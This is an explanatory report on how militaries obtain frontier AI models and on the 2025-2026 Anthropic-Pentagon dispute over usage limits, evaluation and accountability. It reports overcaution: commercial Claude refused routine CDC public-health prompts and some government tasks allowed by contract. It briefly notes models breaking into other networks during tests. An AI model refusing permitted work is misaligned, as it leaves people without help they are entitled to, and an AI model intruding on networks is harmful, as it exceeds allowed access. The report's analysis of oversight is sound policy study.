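# How the way militaries acquire frontier AI shapes safety practice

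## Four ways a military obtains a general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write code, rather than being built for just one of those jobs. A few companies make the most capable ones, called frontier models, and sell them mostly to businesses and the public, but now also to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The best-documented military buyer is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025. In December 2025 it unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Nine months later, the portal had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026,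 *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

A military can obtain a general-purpose AI model by several legal and organisational routes. The route affects who tests the model, whose rules govern its use, who is told about its failures and who is accountable for any damage.

### How a model differs from a weapon built to order

When a defence ministry orders a missile, it specifies the range, weight and accuracy it wants, a supplier builds to that specification, and testers check the finished missile against it. Some military AI still fits this pattern. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 with Palantir, Google and other companies to develop software that could pick out people and objects in satellite images and drone footage. Testers can run such software on a few thousand labelled pictures and count the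 mistakes.

A frontier model is developed in the opposite order. The developer trains it on an enormous amount of data, mainly for civilian customers, and the military works out afterwards how to use it. The number of uses then keeps growing. Vincent found that Pentagon staff can use ChatGPT Mil, the version of OpenAI's chatbot on GenAI.mil, to help fill in travel forms. Toh and Ayoub report that a team led by the software company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model in a Pentagon contest for directing drone swarms, where it would turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. No sensible test plan covers both jobs, and a good score on travel forms is very weak evidence of how well a model would handle drone commands.

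Each new version of a model adds to the testing because the developer trains a replacement, which may behave differently even on tasks nobody meant to change. When a company patches an ordinary program, it can retest just the part it changed. The fullest public account of how the Pentagon handles this is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit by Anthropic, which makes the model Claude. Cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests and their own evaluations before approving each new Claude model for deployment. They gave the model prompts that imitated real work, then compared its answers with those of earlier baselines and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests.

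*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product reached GenAI.mil only after months of security testing. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that the leading company changes "every month", or perhaps every week, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A buyer who wants both the newest model and a thorough test of it will often have to accept an older model or less thorough testing.

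### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the large file containing them and enough computing power can run the model, so it matters where the weights are kept. Most frontier developers keep their weights private, but some publish them. A military can download a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and run it without asking the developer for anything.

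A model's weights don't change once training stops. This was disputed in Anthropic's lawsuit, because a Pentagon memorandum had warned that Claude might "drift" and degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The district court found that a deployed model is static and can't change on its own. That finding rests on Anthropic's own evidence, but the government offered no rebuttal, and the finding is consistent with how these models generally work.

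Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, and a buyer can use it to teach a model military vocabulary, report formats or the habits of a particular staff. It also changes the model's weights and may remove some of the caution that the developer trained into it, so a fine-tuned model counts as a new model for testing purposes.

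A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because of its training, or when an added filter blocks the request. Models can refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, presumably because a disease specialist's routine questions looked too much like those of somebody planning an attack. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

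Developers also surround a model with filters, monitors and access controls, which engineers call a safety stack. The district court described three layers on commercial Claude: training that steers the model towards human intentions, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes interrupt it, and a usage policy that sets out what customers may do. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, has less protection. Its monitor assigns risk scores to prompts but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

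A model's refusals therefore don't match the written rules. A federal appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Pentagon work. A model could refuse to help a soldier with a task that the contract allows, yet readily help with one that the contract forbids.

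### Where the model runs

The simplest way to supply a model is through the developer's own cloud, which is how people use chatbots at home. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and the customer sends requests there. The developer can record or filter requests, suspend an account, or quickly replace the model.

On a classified network, a copy of the weights sits on computers cut off from the public internet, and the developer sees only what the customer chooses to report. For Claude on Pentagon systems, the district court found that Anthropic's role ended once it provided the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, the company could not view prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

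Government clouds fall between these two, and the Pentagon grades them by Impact Level. Level 5 is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data, and the models on GenAI.mil are approved for it. Level 6 covers information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is above that.

The setting also determines what a model can do, and so what there is to test. A chat window returns text, while an agent is a model with access to tools that carries out a string of steps by itself. The district court noted that the risk of error grows when a model acts with little supervision. Insiders give conflicting accounts of whether GenAI.mil users can build agents. In the War Department's spring 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, officials said that staff had already deployed hundreds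 of thousands of agents on the portal. That September, one official told Vincent that he or she could not build them there at all. Perhaps they were using the word differently, or had different access.

### The four channels

An acquisition channel is the legal and organisational route by which a military obtains a model. There are four main ones.

Commercial licensing means using a product under the developer's terms, directly or through a reseller, a cloud provider or an integrator. An integrator is a contractor, such as Palantir, that builds another company's model into a system it sells to the military. Google's Gemini for Government, the first product on the GenAI.mil portal, is a current but imperfect example. When Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the same portal, the Pentagon insisted on its own terms of use instead of Anthropic's.

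In defence contracting, a defence ministry and a supplier negotiate an agreement for military work. In the United States this is often an "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract that falls outside the main federal procurement rules and is frequently for a prototype. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, for example, began in July 2025 as one of four prototype contracts, each worth up to $200 million, and the paperwork now includes a contract for its work on classified networks. These details are public because The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

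An in-house government laboratory is a state body that trains, adapts or hosts models on systems it controls. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. Although a private company trained the model, the arrangement counts as in-house because the state owns the machine and decides who may use it.

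Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, companies and universities serve military development, and making military technology serve civilian development. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

### How the channels mix

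Few real cases involve only one channel, and the Pentagon has obtained Claude through several. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon could get Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defence contractors were also building Claude into their own products. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a direct two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later Anthropic announced a separate deal with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to supply all three branches of government.

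Each of these arrangements had its own paperwork, which made it hard to say whose rules applied. The district court found that the partners had accepted a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When a disagreement arose over Claude's part in a military operation, the Pentagon's memorandum cited the terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". An agreement between two companies was thus supposed to settle what the military could do.

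Integrators also complicate testing. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced that it was already supplying models through a workspace run on Ask Sage's software and through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on use, it kept these systems but replaced the models in them. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by September 2026 all the Maven work had moved to other suppliers, along with about 90% of classified work overall. An officer at a Maven screen might see much the same display as before, but whatever testers had learned about Claude would not carry over to the model that replaced it.

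### Five safety practices

The channels can be compared on five practices: evaluation, usage policy, secrecy, red-teaming access and accountability.

Evaluation is good when people with no stake in the sale test the exact version that will go into service, on the tasks it will perform, and test again whenever the model or the system around it changes. Under a good usage policy, the people using the model know plainly which uses are off limits, and someone has the means to notice a breach and stop it. Good secrecy practice protects details an enemy could exploit but lets legislators, and as far as possible the public, learn which models are in use, how they performed in tests and what has gone wrong. Toh and Ayoub found that Congress and the public often lack even basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they work.

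Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming access is good when skilled outsiders can attack the model as the military runs it, including in classified settings, and can report to someone with the power to withhold it from use. Accountability is good when there are records of what the model produced and who acted on it, and when an identifiable person or body must explain and remedy any harm.

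### Dates, 2017 to December 2026

- 2017: The Pentagon launches Project Maven.
- June 2018: Google, after protests by its staff, decides not to renew its Maven contract.
- 2022: The Pentagon awards Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2024: OpenAI drops the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy.
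- 2024: US defence and intelligence agencies begin using Claude. The Pentagon creates its Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell to promote the use of such models.
- January 2025: OpenAI agrees to install a model at Los Alamos.
- March 2025: The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov through partner platforms.
- July 14, 2025: The CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- December 2025: The Pentagon unveils GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini as its first model.
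- January 9, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- February 27, 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces that the Pentagon will designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds.
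- March 9, 2026: Anthropic sues in two federal courts, in California and in Washington.
- March 26, 2026: Judge Rita Lin, in California, rules for Anthropic at a preliminary stage, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.
- April 8, 2026: The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
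- May 1, 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). They are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.
- June 2026: Trump directs the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reports.
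- August 27, 2026: The California court gives Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims.
- August 31, 2026: ChatGPT and xAI's Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil.
- September 25, 2026: The appeals court upholds the designation by two votes to one.
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case.
- November 20, 2026: The request is still pending, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

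## The case for limits set by the developer: commercial licensing

Frontier developers put most of their safety conditions into public usage policies, which customers accept when they license a model. A military that buys a commercial licence therefore starts from the same rules as a law firm. Supporters of commercial licensing see this as its strength, because the company that trained the model has probably seen more of its mistakes than anyone else, and because the company's limits apply even to buyers who would never have asked for any.

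### How the rules reach the user

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers direct users of Claude, customers who get it through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller, and the end users of any product that includes it. None of them may use Claude to design weapons, write targeting or fire-control software, or track people without their consent. A clause on surveillance also rules out "battlefield management". If Anthropic suspects a breach, it can warn the customer, slow the service or close the account.

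An army that followed all these restrictions could use Claude for little beyond paperwork, so the policy allows exceptions. Anthropic may sign contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* lists what the company considers: whether the model suits the job, what the law allows the agency to do, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, and how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic. The company also considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under, which a rifle supplier doesn't normally assess.

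The special terms then have to pass through a chain of contracts. When the Pentagon began using Claude through partner platforms, the partners agreed to the usage policy, and an addendum for government work adjusted it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its Washington lawsuit, describes the Pentagon as operating under both documents. But a contract generally binds only the parties who sign it. An intelligence analyst at the end of the chain may never have seen either document, and depends on the partner or a superior to pass on the rules.

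### From bans to approvals

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "military and warfare" as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had removed those words but kept a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the new wording put legality ahead of safety, since a good deal of warfare is lawful. OpenAI's public changelog still describes the January 10 revision as an effort to be clearer and give more specific guidance, and does not mention the military.

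OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, 2026, still bans the development, procurement and use of weapons. It also bans national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them. The 2025 version already required approval for national security and intelligence work, so the main change to that rule is the addition of law enforcement. Approved partners can also get case-by-case exceptions to other rules. In less than three years, OpenAI has moved from refusing military customers, at least on paper, to vetting them.

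OpenAI's tests for approval are in a separate set of principles, which the usage policy now incorporates. Under these principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", or attempts to evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive operations or targeting systems, but it promises extra scrutiny of targeting systems. When OpenAI announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, it listed any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems as a red line. The principles are looser, because people need not decide on each action if they have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the time limit. A drone that chose its own targets inside a marked zone for an hour would seem to cross the red line, yet it might be allowed under the principles.

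Google made a broader promise and later withdrew it. After its staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, the company published principles under which it would not "design or deploy" AI for weapons or surveillance. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google removed that section on February 4, 2025, and replaced it with a general commitment to human oversight and due diligence. Two weeks later, a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025) asked Google's chief executive to explain the decision and to say whether any Google product could already count as a weapon.

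In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but Fortune (2026) observed that this time the leadership did not back down. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

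Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. But outsiders can no longer point to a published rule that requires it to refuse. Its withdrawal also seems to have deprived the Pentagon of little, because Applied Intuition's team plans to use an OpenAI model in what looks like the same contest.

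### When anyone can download the model

Meta loosened its rules in November 2024, after OpenAI and before Google, but its case is different because it publishes the weights of its Llama models. Anyone who downloads Llama accepts a licence that forbids military use, warfare and espionage. Meta announced an exception for US agencies working on national security and for their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It gave similar permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union, but the licence still bars other militaries.

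Meta has very little power to make users comply with its licence. A developer that hosts its model can look for suspicious requests and close the account, but it can't do either once somebody has copied the weights onto a private computer, and a new version of the licence doesn't delete the old file. Meta could end the user's permission and go to court. That might worry an American contractor with a reputation and money to lose, but it probably wouldn't worry a foreign military.

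Days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used an older Llama model to build a chatbot for military purposes. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised. The licence had therefore kept out American defence contractors, who complied with it, without stopping researchers linked to the Chinese army.

Some Western open-weight licences do not set such a limit. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what the models are used for. Chinese developers have often chosen similarly permissive terms.

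A developer that releases a model's weights can still limit the model before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by training the model to refuse. Refusals are the weaker protection, because a buyer with the weights can fine-tune them away. Open weights have a safety advantage for a careful military, which can test one version for as long as it likes, knowing that no supplier will replace or withdraw it. But the buyer is then doing the safety work, so the case for limits set by the developer mostly no longer applies.

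### Claude Gov

In June 2024, Anthropic made its first exceptions for government, allowing a few carefully selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples included fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns, and warning of military moves early enough for diplomats to act. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions covered only models it had graded at AI Safety Level 2 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which adds safeguards as models become more dangerous.

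Anthropic then introduced Claude Gov. Ordinary Claude may refuse to work with a document marked secret, which is a sensible precaution with the general public but doesn't help an intelligence officer. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from its California lawsuit, Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. After feedback from the agencies, Anthropic also worked to improve the model's grasp of important languages and cybersecurity data.

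The written terms also grew looser. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but they still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which in this dispute means using Claude to kill without human oversight. The Pentagon had been content to work under such restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the restrictions were in force.

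The public would have struggled to learn how far the exceptions went. In December 2025, Anthropic's help page on exceptions gave foreign intelligence analysis as its example and stated that the ban on malicious cyber operations remained. Anthropic may not regard lawful government hacking as malicious, but the public learned of the permission for offensive cyber work from a court record. The Intercept caught OpenAI's deletion in 2024 because anyone could compare the old public page with the new one, which outsiders usually can't do when the changes are in a private addendum.

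In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans, which became famous as its "red lines". They were also what remained of a much wider set of prohibitions after about eighteen months of exceptions.

### The disease control agency's refusals

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it had the wrong version of the product, one with safeguards meant for the public. The remedy was to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise.

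The problem seems to have taken some time to resolve. In an email from its negotiations with the Pentagon, written in December 2025 or later, Anthropic described it as "almost resolved". Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly against the company. The district court was not persuaded, because nothing in the record suggested that the agency thought Anthropic had been malicious or even careless, or that the agency disliked the solution.

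A public health agency with a legitimate need had to wait for a vendor to help. This was a real drawback, though it would be wrong to treat it as sabotage. A few weeks' delay may not matter for routine work but could matter a lot in an outbreak. Anthropic now runs programmes through which life scientists and security researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. These should make such cases easier to settle, though somebody still has to apply and Anthropic still decides.

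### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic's argument about weapons is based on reliability. In an email on January 15, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. According to the complaint, part of the technical reason is that a language model picks its words by sampling from a range of likely continuations, so it can answer the same question differently each time and can give wrong answers in confident language. An officer reading a draft report can catch such a mistake, but if the model is choosing targets with nobody checking, the mistake may kill someone before anyone notices it.

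In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he objected that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and he wrote that it had not accepted.

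Anthropic knows less about how Claude would perform in lethal autonomous warfare than readers of its argument may assume. The company stated in the complaint that it had never tested Claude for this use. It knows that Claude makes mistakes in general, and it has no evidence that Claude would make acceptably few here. That is a good reason not to sell Claude for this purpose, much as a drug company that has never run a trial in children shouldn't recommend the drug for children, but it doesn't show how well Claude would perform. Anthropic can't learn much from military practice either, because it doesn't see the Pentagon's prompts or run its evaluations, so the people who know the model best work in a different organisation from those who best know its military use.

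The case for the limit on surveillance rests on a gap in the law. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently people had some protection because combining millions of records took so much labour. Amodei argued that powerful AI removes that protection because it can automatically combine the records into a full picture of anyone's life, across a whole population. Legislators who wrote the rules for human analysts never had to consider this. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

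The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in response that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. His answer on surveillance did not address Amodei's example, which is a practice that is legal now. If buying and analysing the records are both lawful, a contract for "all lawful uses" would permit the practice, whatever the Pentagon currently wants to do.

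Improvements in models will also affect the two limits differently. As models become more reliable, the case against using them in autonomous weapons weakens, which Amodei more or less accepts. The concern about mass surveillance grows, because better models make it easier. Knowing how Claude fails qualifies Anthropic well to set the weapons limit, but much less well to decide how much a government should know about its citizens. Anthropic needs some other authority for that decision.

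### The objection to unelected firms

Hegseth rejected limits set by the developer when he announced the break with Anthropic in February 2026, writing that the president and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Common Dreams had quoted Parnell as saying that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Voters can remove a president and courts can review what his officials do, but neither has much control over a company's view of acceptable warfare, which may change with its management or its need for revenue. OpenAI and Google each dropped a promise about military work without asking anyone's permission, which lends the objection some support because a company could tighten its rules on its own too.

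Limits set by the developer also raise the question of who decides on exceptions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, declared in court that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations, and the district court found no evidence of any restriction beyond the usage policy. Still, a company that grants exceptions case by case has a say in operations, at least at the margins, while one that grants none applies its rules even in circumstances it may not have foreseen.

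OpenAI accepts much of the objection. In its principles it concedes that it "is not elected" and argues that democratic institutions, rather than a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. It still keeps its own list of uses it won't support. These positions can be consistent, since a company can believe that legislators should write the rules and still decline some work until they do.

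Anthropic's reply made a similar argument. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and Anthropic would help with the handover. On this view, Anthropic was only describing what it was prepared to sell and had no power to stop the military from acting. Amodei also told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed an operation. This suggests that they did little to hinder the military, but it also makes it hard to show that they prevented any harm. The restrictions did have an effect elsewhere in government. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's rules on surveillance.

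The reply is convincing if the buyer can switch to another supplier. In March 2026 Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and while that lasted, Anthropic's refusal had some of the force of a veto. By September, after the two sides had split, most of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Competition therefore answers the complaint about unelected executives, but only by making any one company's limits easy to avoid. Hegseth had made this point to Amodei in person on February 24, when he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them.

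## The case for limits set by the buyer: defence contracts and "any lawful use"

Those other vendors were willing to sell on the Pentagon's terms, which let the military use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. The limits come from the Constitution, statutes, the laws of war and the department's own directives, and military commanders and lawyers apply them. A developer can turn the contract down, but once it signs, it generally has no usage limits of its own to enforce.

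### What each type of contract gives the supplier

Standard federal procurement follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook that sets most terms in advance. An agency that buys commercial software this way normally accepts the supplier's ordinary licence, except for terms that conflict with federal law or don't meet the agency's needs. In a dispute, the supplier submits a claim to the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract. It can appeal the officer's decision to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, but it usually has to keep working in the meantime.

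These bodies mostly award money, which is a better remedy for an unpaid invoice than for a forbidden use. A developer whose model had helped to track Americans unlawfully would struggle to show what it had lost, and the people tracked would have no part in the case. The standard rules protect a supplier better against blacklisting, because an agency that wants to bar a company from future work ordinarily has to give it notice and a chance to respond.

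An other transaction agreement leaves much more to negotiation. Congress created this type of contract partly to attract companies that the standard rules had put off. The usual disputes procedure doesn't apply, so the parties write their own, along with their own terms on data, intellectual property and testing. A developer can therefore get better terms than the regulation would give it if the Pentagon badly wants its model, but may get worse ones if it has several close rivals. The first contract can matter for a long time, because after a successful prototype the Pentagon may award the production work without a new competition.

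A developer working as a subcontractor has a contract with an integrator but none with the government. The integrator answers to the Pentagon for the whole system. The developer's limits bind the military only if the integrator accepts them and includes them in its own contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon can also require the integrator to impose government terms on the developer. A subcontractor usually can't bring its own claim against the government.

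### The January 2026 memo

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy memo giving officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department obtains AI services. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. In a heading quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" on responsible AI. He asked for the newest models within 30 days of public release, a demanding schedule for a department that had spent months testing ChatGPT for an unclassified portal.

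An "any lawful use" clause can override a usage policy, but a model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will keep refusing them until someone retrains it or changes its filters.

Pentagon officials' best-known argument for the rule is that elected leaders should command the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gave a more practical version. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can plan around a known restriction much more easily than one whose meaning depends on how the supplier interprets its contract.

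Michael made the same complaint in the memorandum he wrote to justify excluding Anthropic, where he accused the company of seeking an "operational veto". His main example was a remark by an Anthropic executive to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, which Michael took as questioning Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The evidence for an attempted veto is weak, because the district court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

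Still, the worry remains even if Anthropic has no hidden switch, because "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" have unclear boundaries, and a contractor afraid of breaching its licence might hesitate at a bad moment. An early analysis in Lawfare found serious legal faults in the designation but accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability. Under "any lawful use", questions about what is allowed go to military lawyers, who already advise commanders during operations. The drawback is that the organisation that wants to carry out an operation also decides, often in secret, whether it is allowed.

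The Pentagon also wants to avoid depending on one model. If each developer had its own list of forbidden uses, officials would have to check every mission against a new list whenever they switched models. A standard clause makes suppliers easier to replace, which limits the damage if one fails, raises its prices or changes its mind. It also reduces the bargaining power of any developer that wants stricter terms than its rivals.

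### What the July 2025 contracts contain

The four prototype contracts of July 2025 predate the memo and show a closer relationship between the companies and the Pentagon than the later quarrel would suggest. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each contract, but it had not promised that amount. Biddle found much the same general terms in the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies would build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and refine their models for areas including autonomous systems.

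The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how well their models performed and how the technology was likely to develop. Google was also to run seminars on responsible use of AI and report on how US adversaries use it.

This exchange could improve safety. Anthropic doesn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so test data based on military tasks would be one of the few ways it could learn how Claude behaves on those tasks. But the contracts allowed the Pentagon to share such data but didn't require it to, and the released pages don't show how much any company received.

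The companies also agreed to supply "risk forecasting" and to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to an imagined situation. According to the contracts, developers have a clear view of what is coming next and can help the Pentagon avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised OpenAI's change of policy in 2024 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Biddle that this was a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies' forecasts have offered little evidence and favoured speculative dangers that make their products look powerful. She also pointed out that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into other companies' networks during tests.

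Khlaaf is right that a seller shouldn't be the judge of its own product. But a developer often knows about a new model's faults months before outsiders do, so a buyer should ask about them. The forecasts would be more useful if an independent body checked them, which the general terms Biddle describes don't require.

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that Anthropic and OpenAI had proclaimed red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing agreements to build "autonomous systems" for the military. The phrase could cover a supply drone or a program that patches software, so the contracts don't prove that either company broke its word. But they show that Anthropic objected to fewer military uses than its reputation might suggest.

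### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. The district court described their private exchanges as respectful throughout. Both sides also made their case in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

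When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and indispensable.

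Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Hegseth followed with the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred even a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

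The paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. The determination relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. The notice reached Anthropic on March 4, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

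Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, noted that the government has usually reserved the supply-chain risk label for companies it suspects of ties to hostile states. In a statement that March, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models to the military "at nominal cost" so that troops would not lose them during major combat operations.

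### The August ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin's final ruling in California on August 27 dealt with Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation under section 3252 of the military procurement laws. Congress passed that section in 2010 because it feared foreign powers would tamper with military computers. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this definition covers covert acts, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by arguing openly and stubbornly about a contract.

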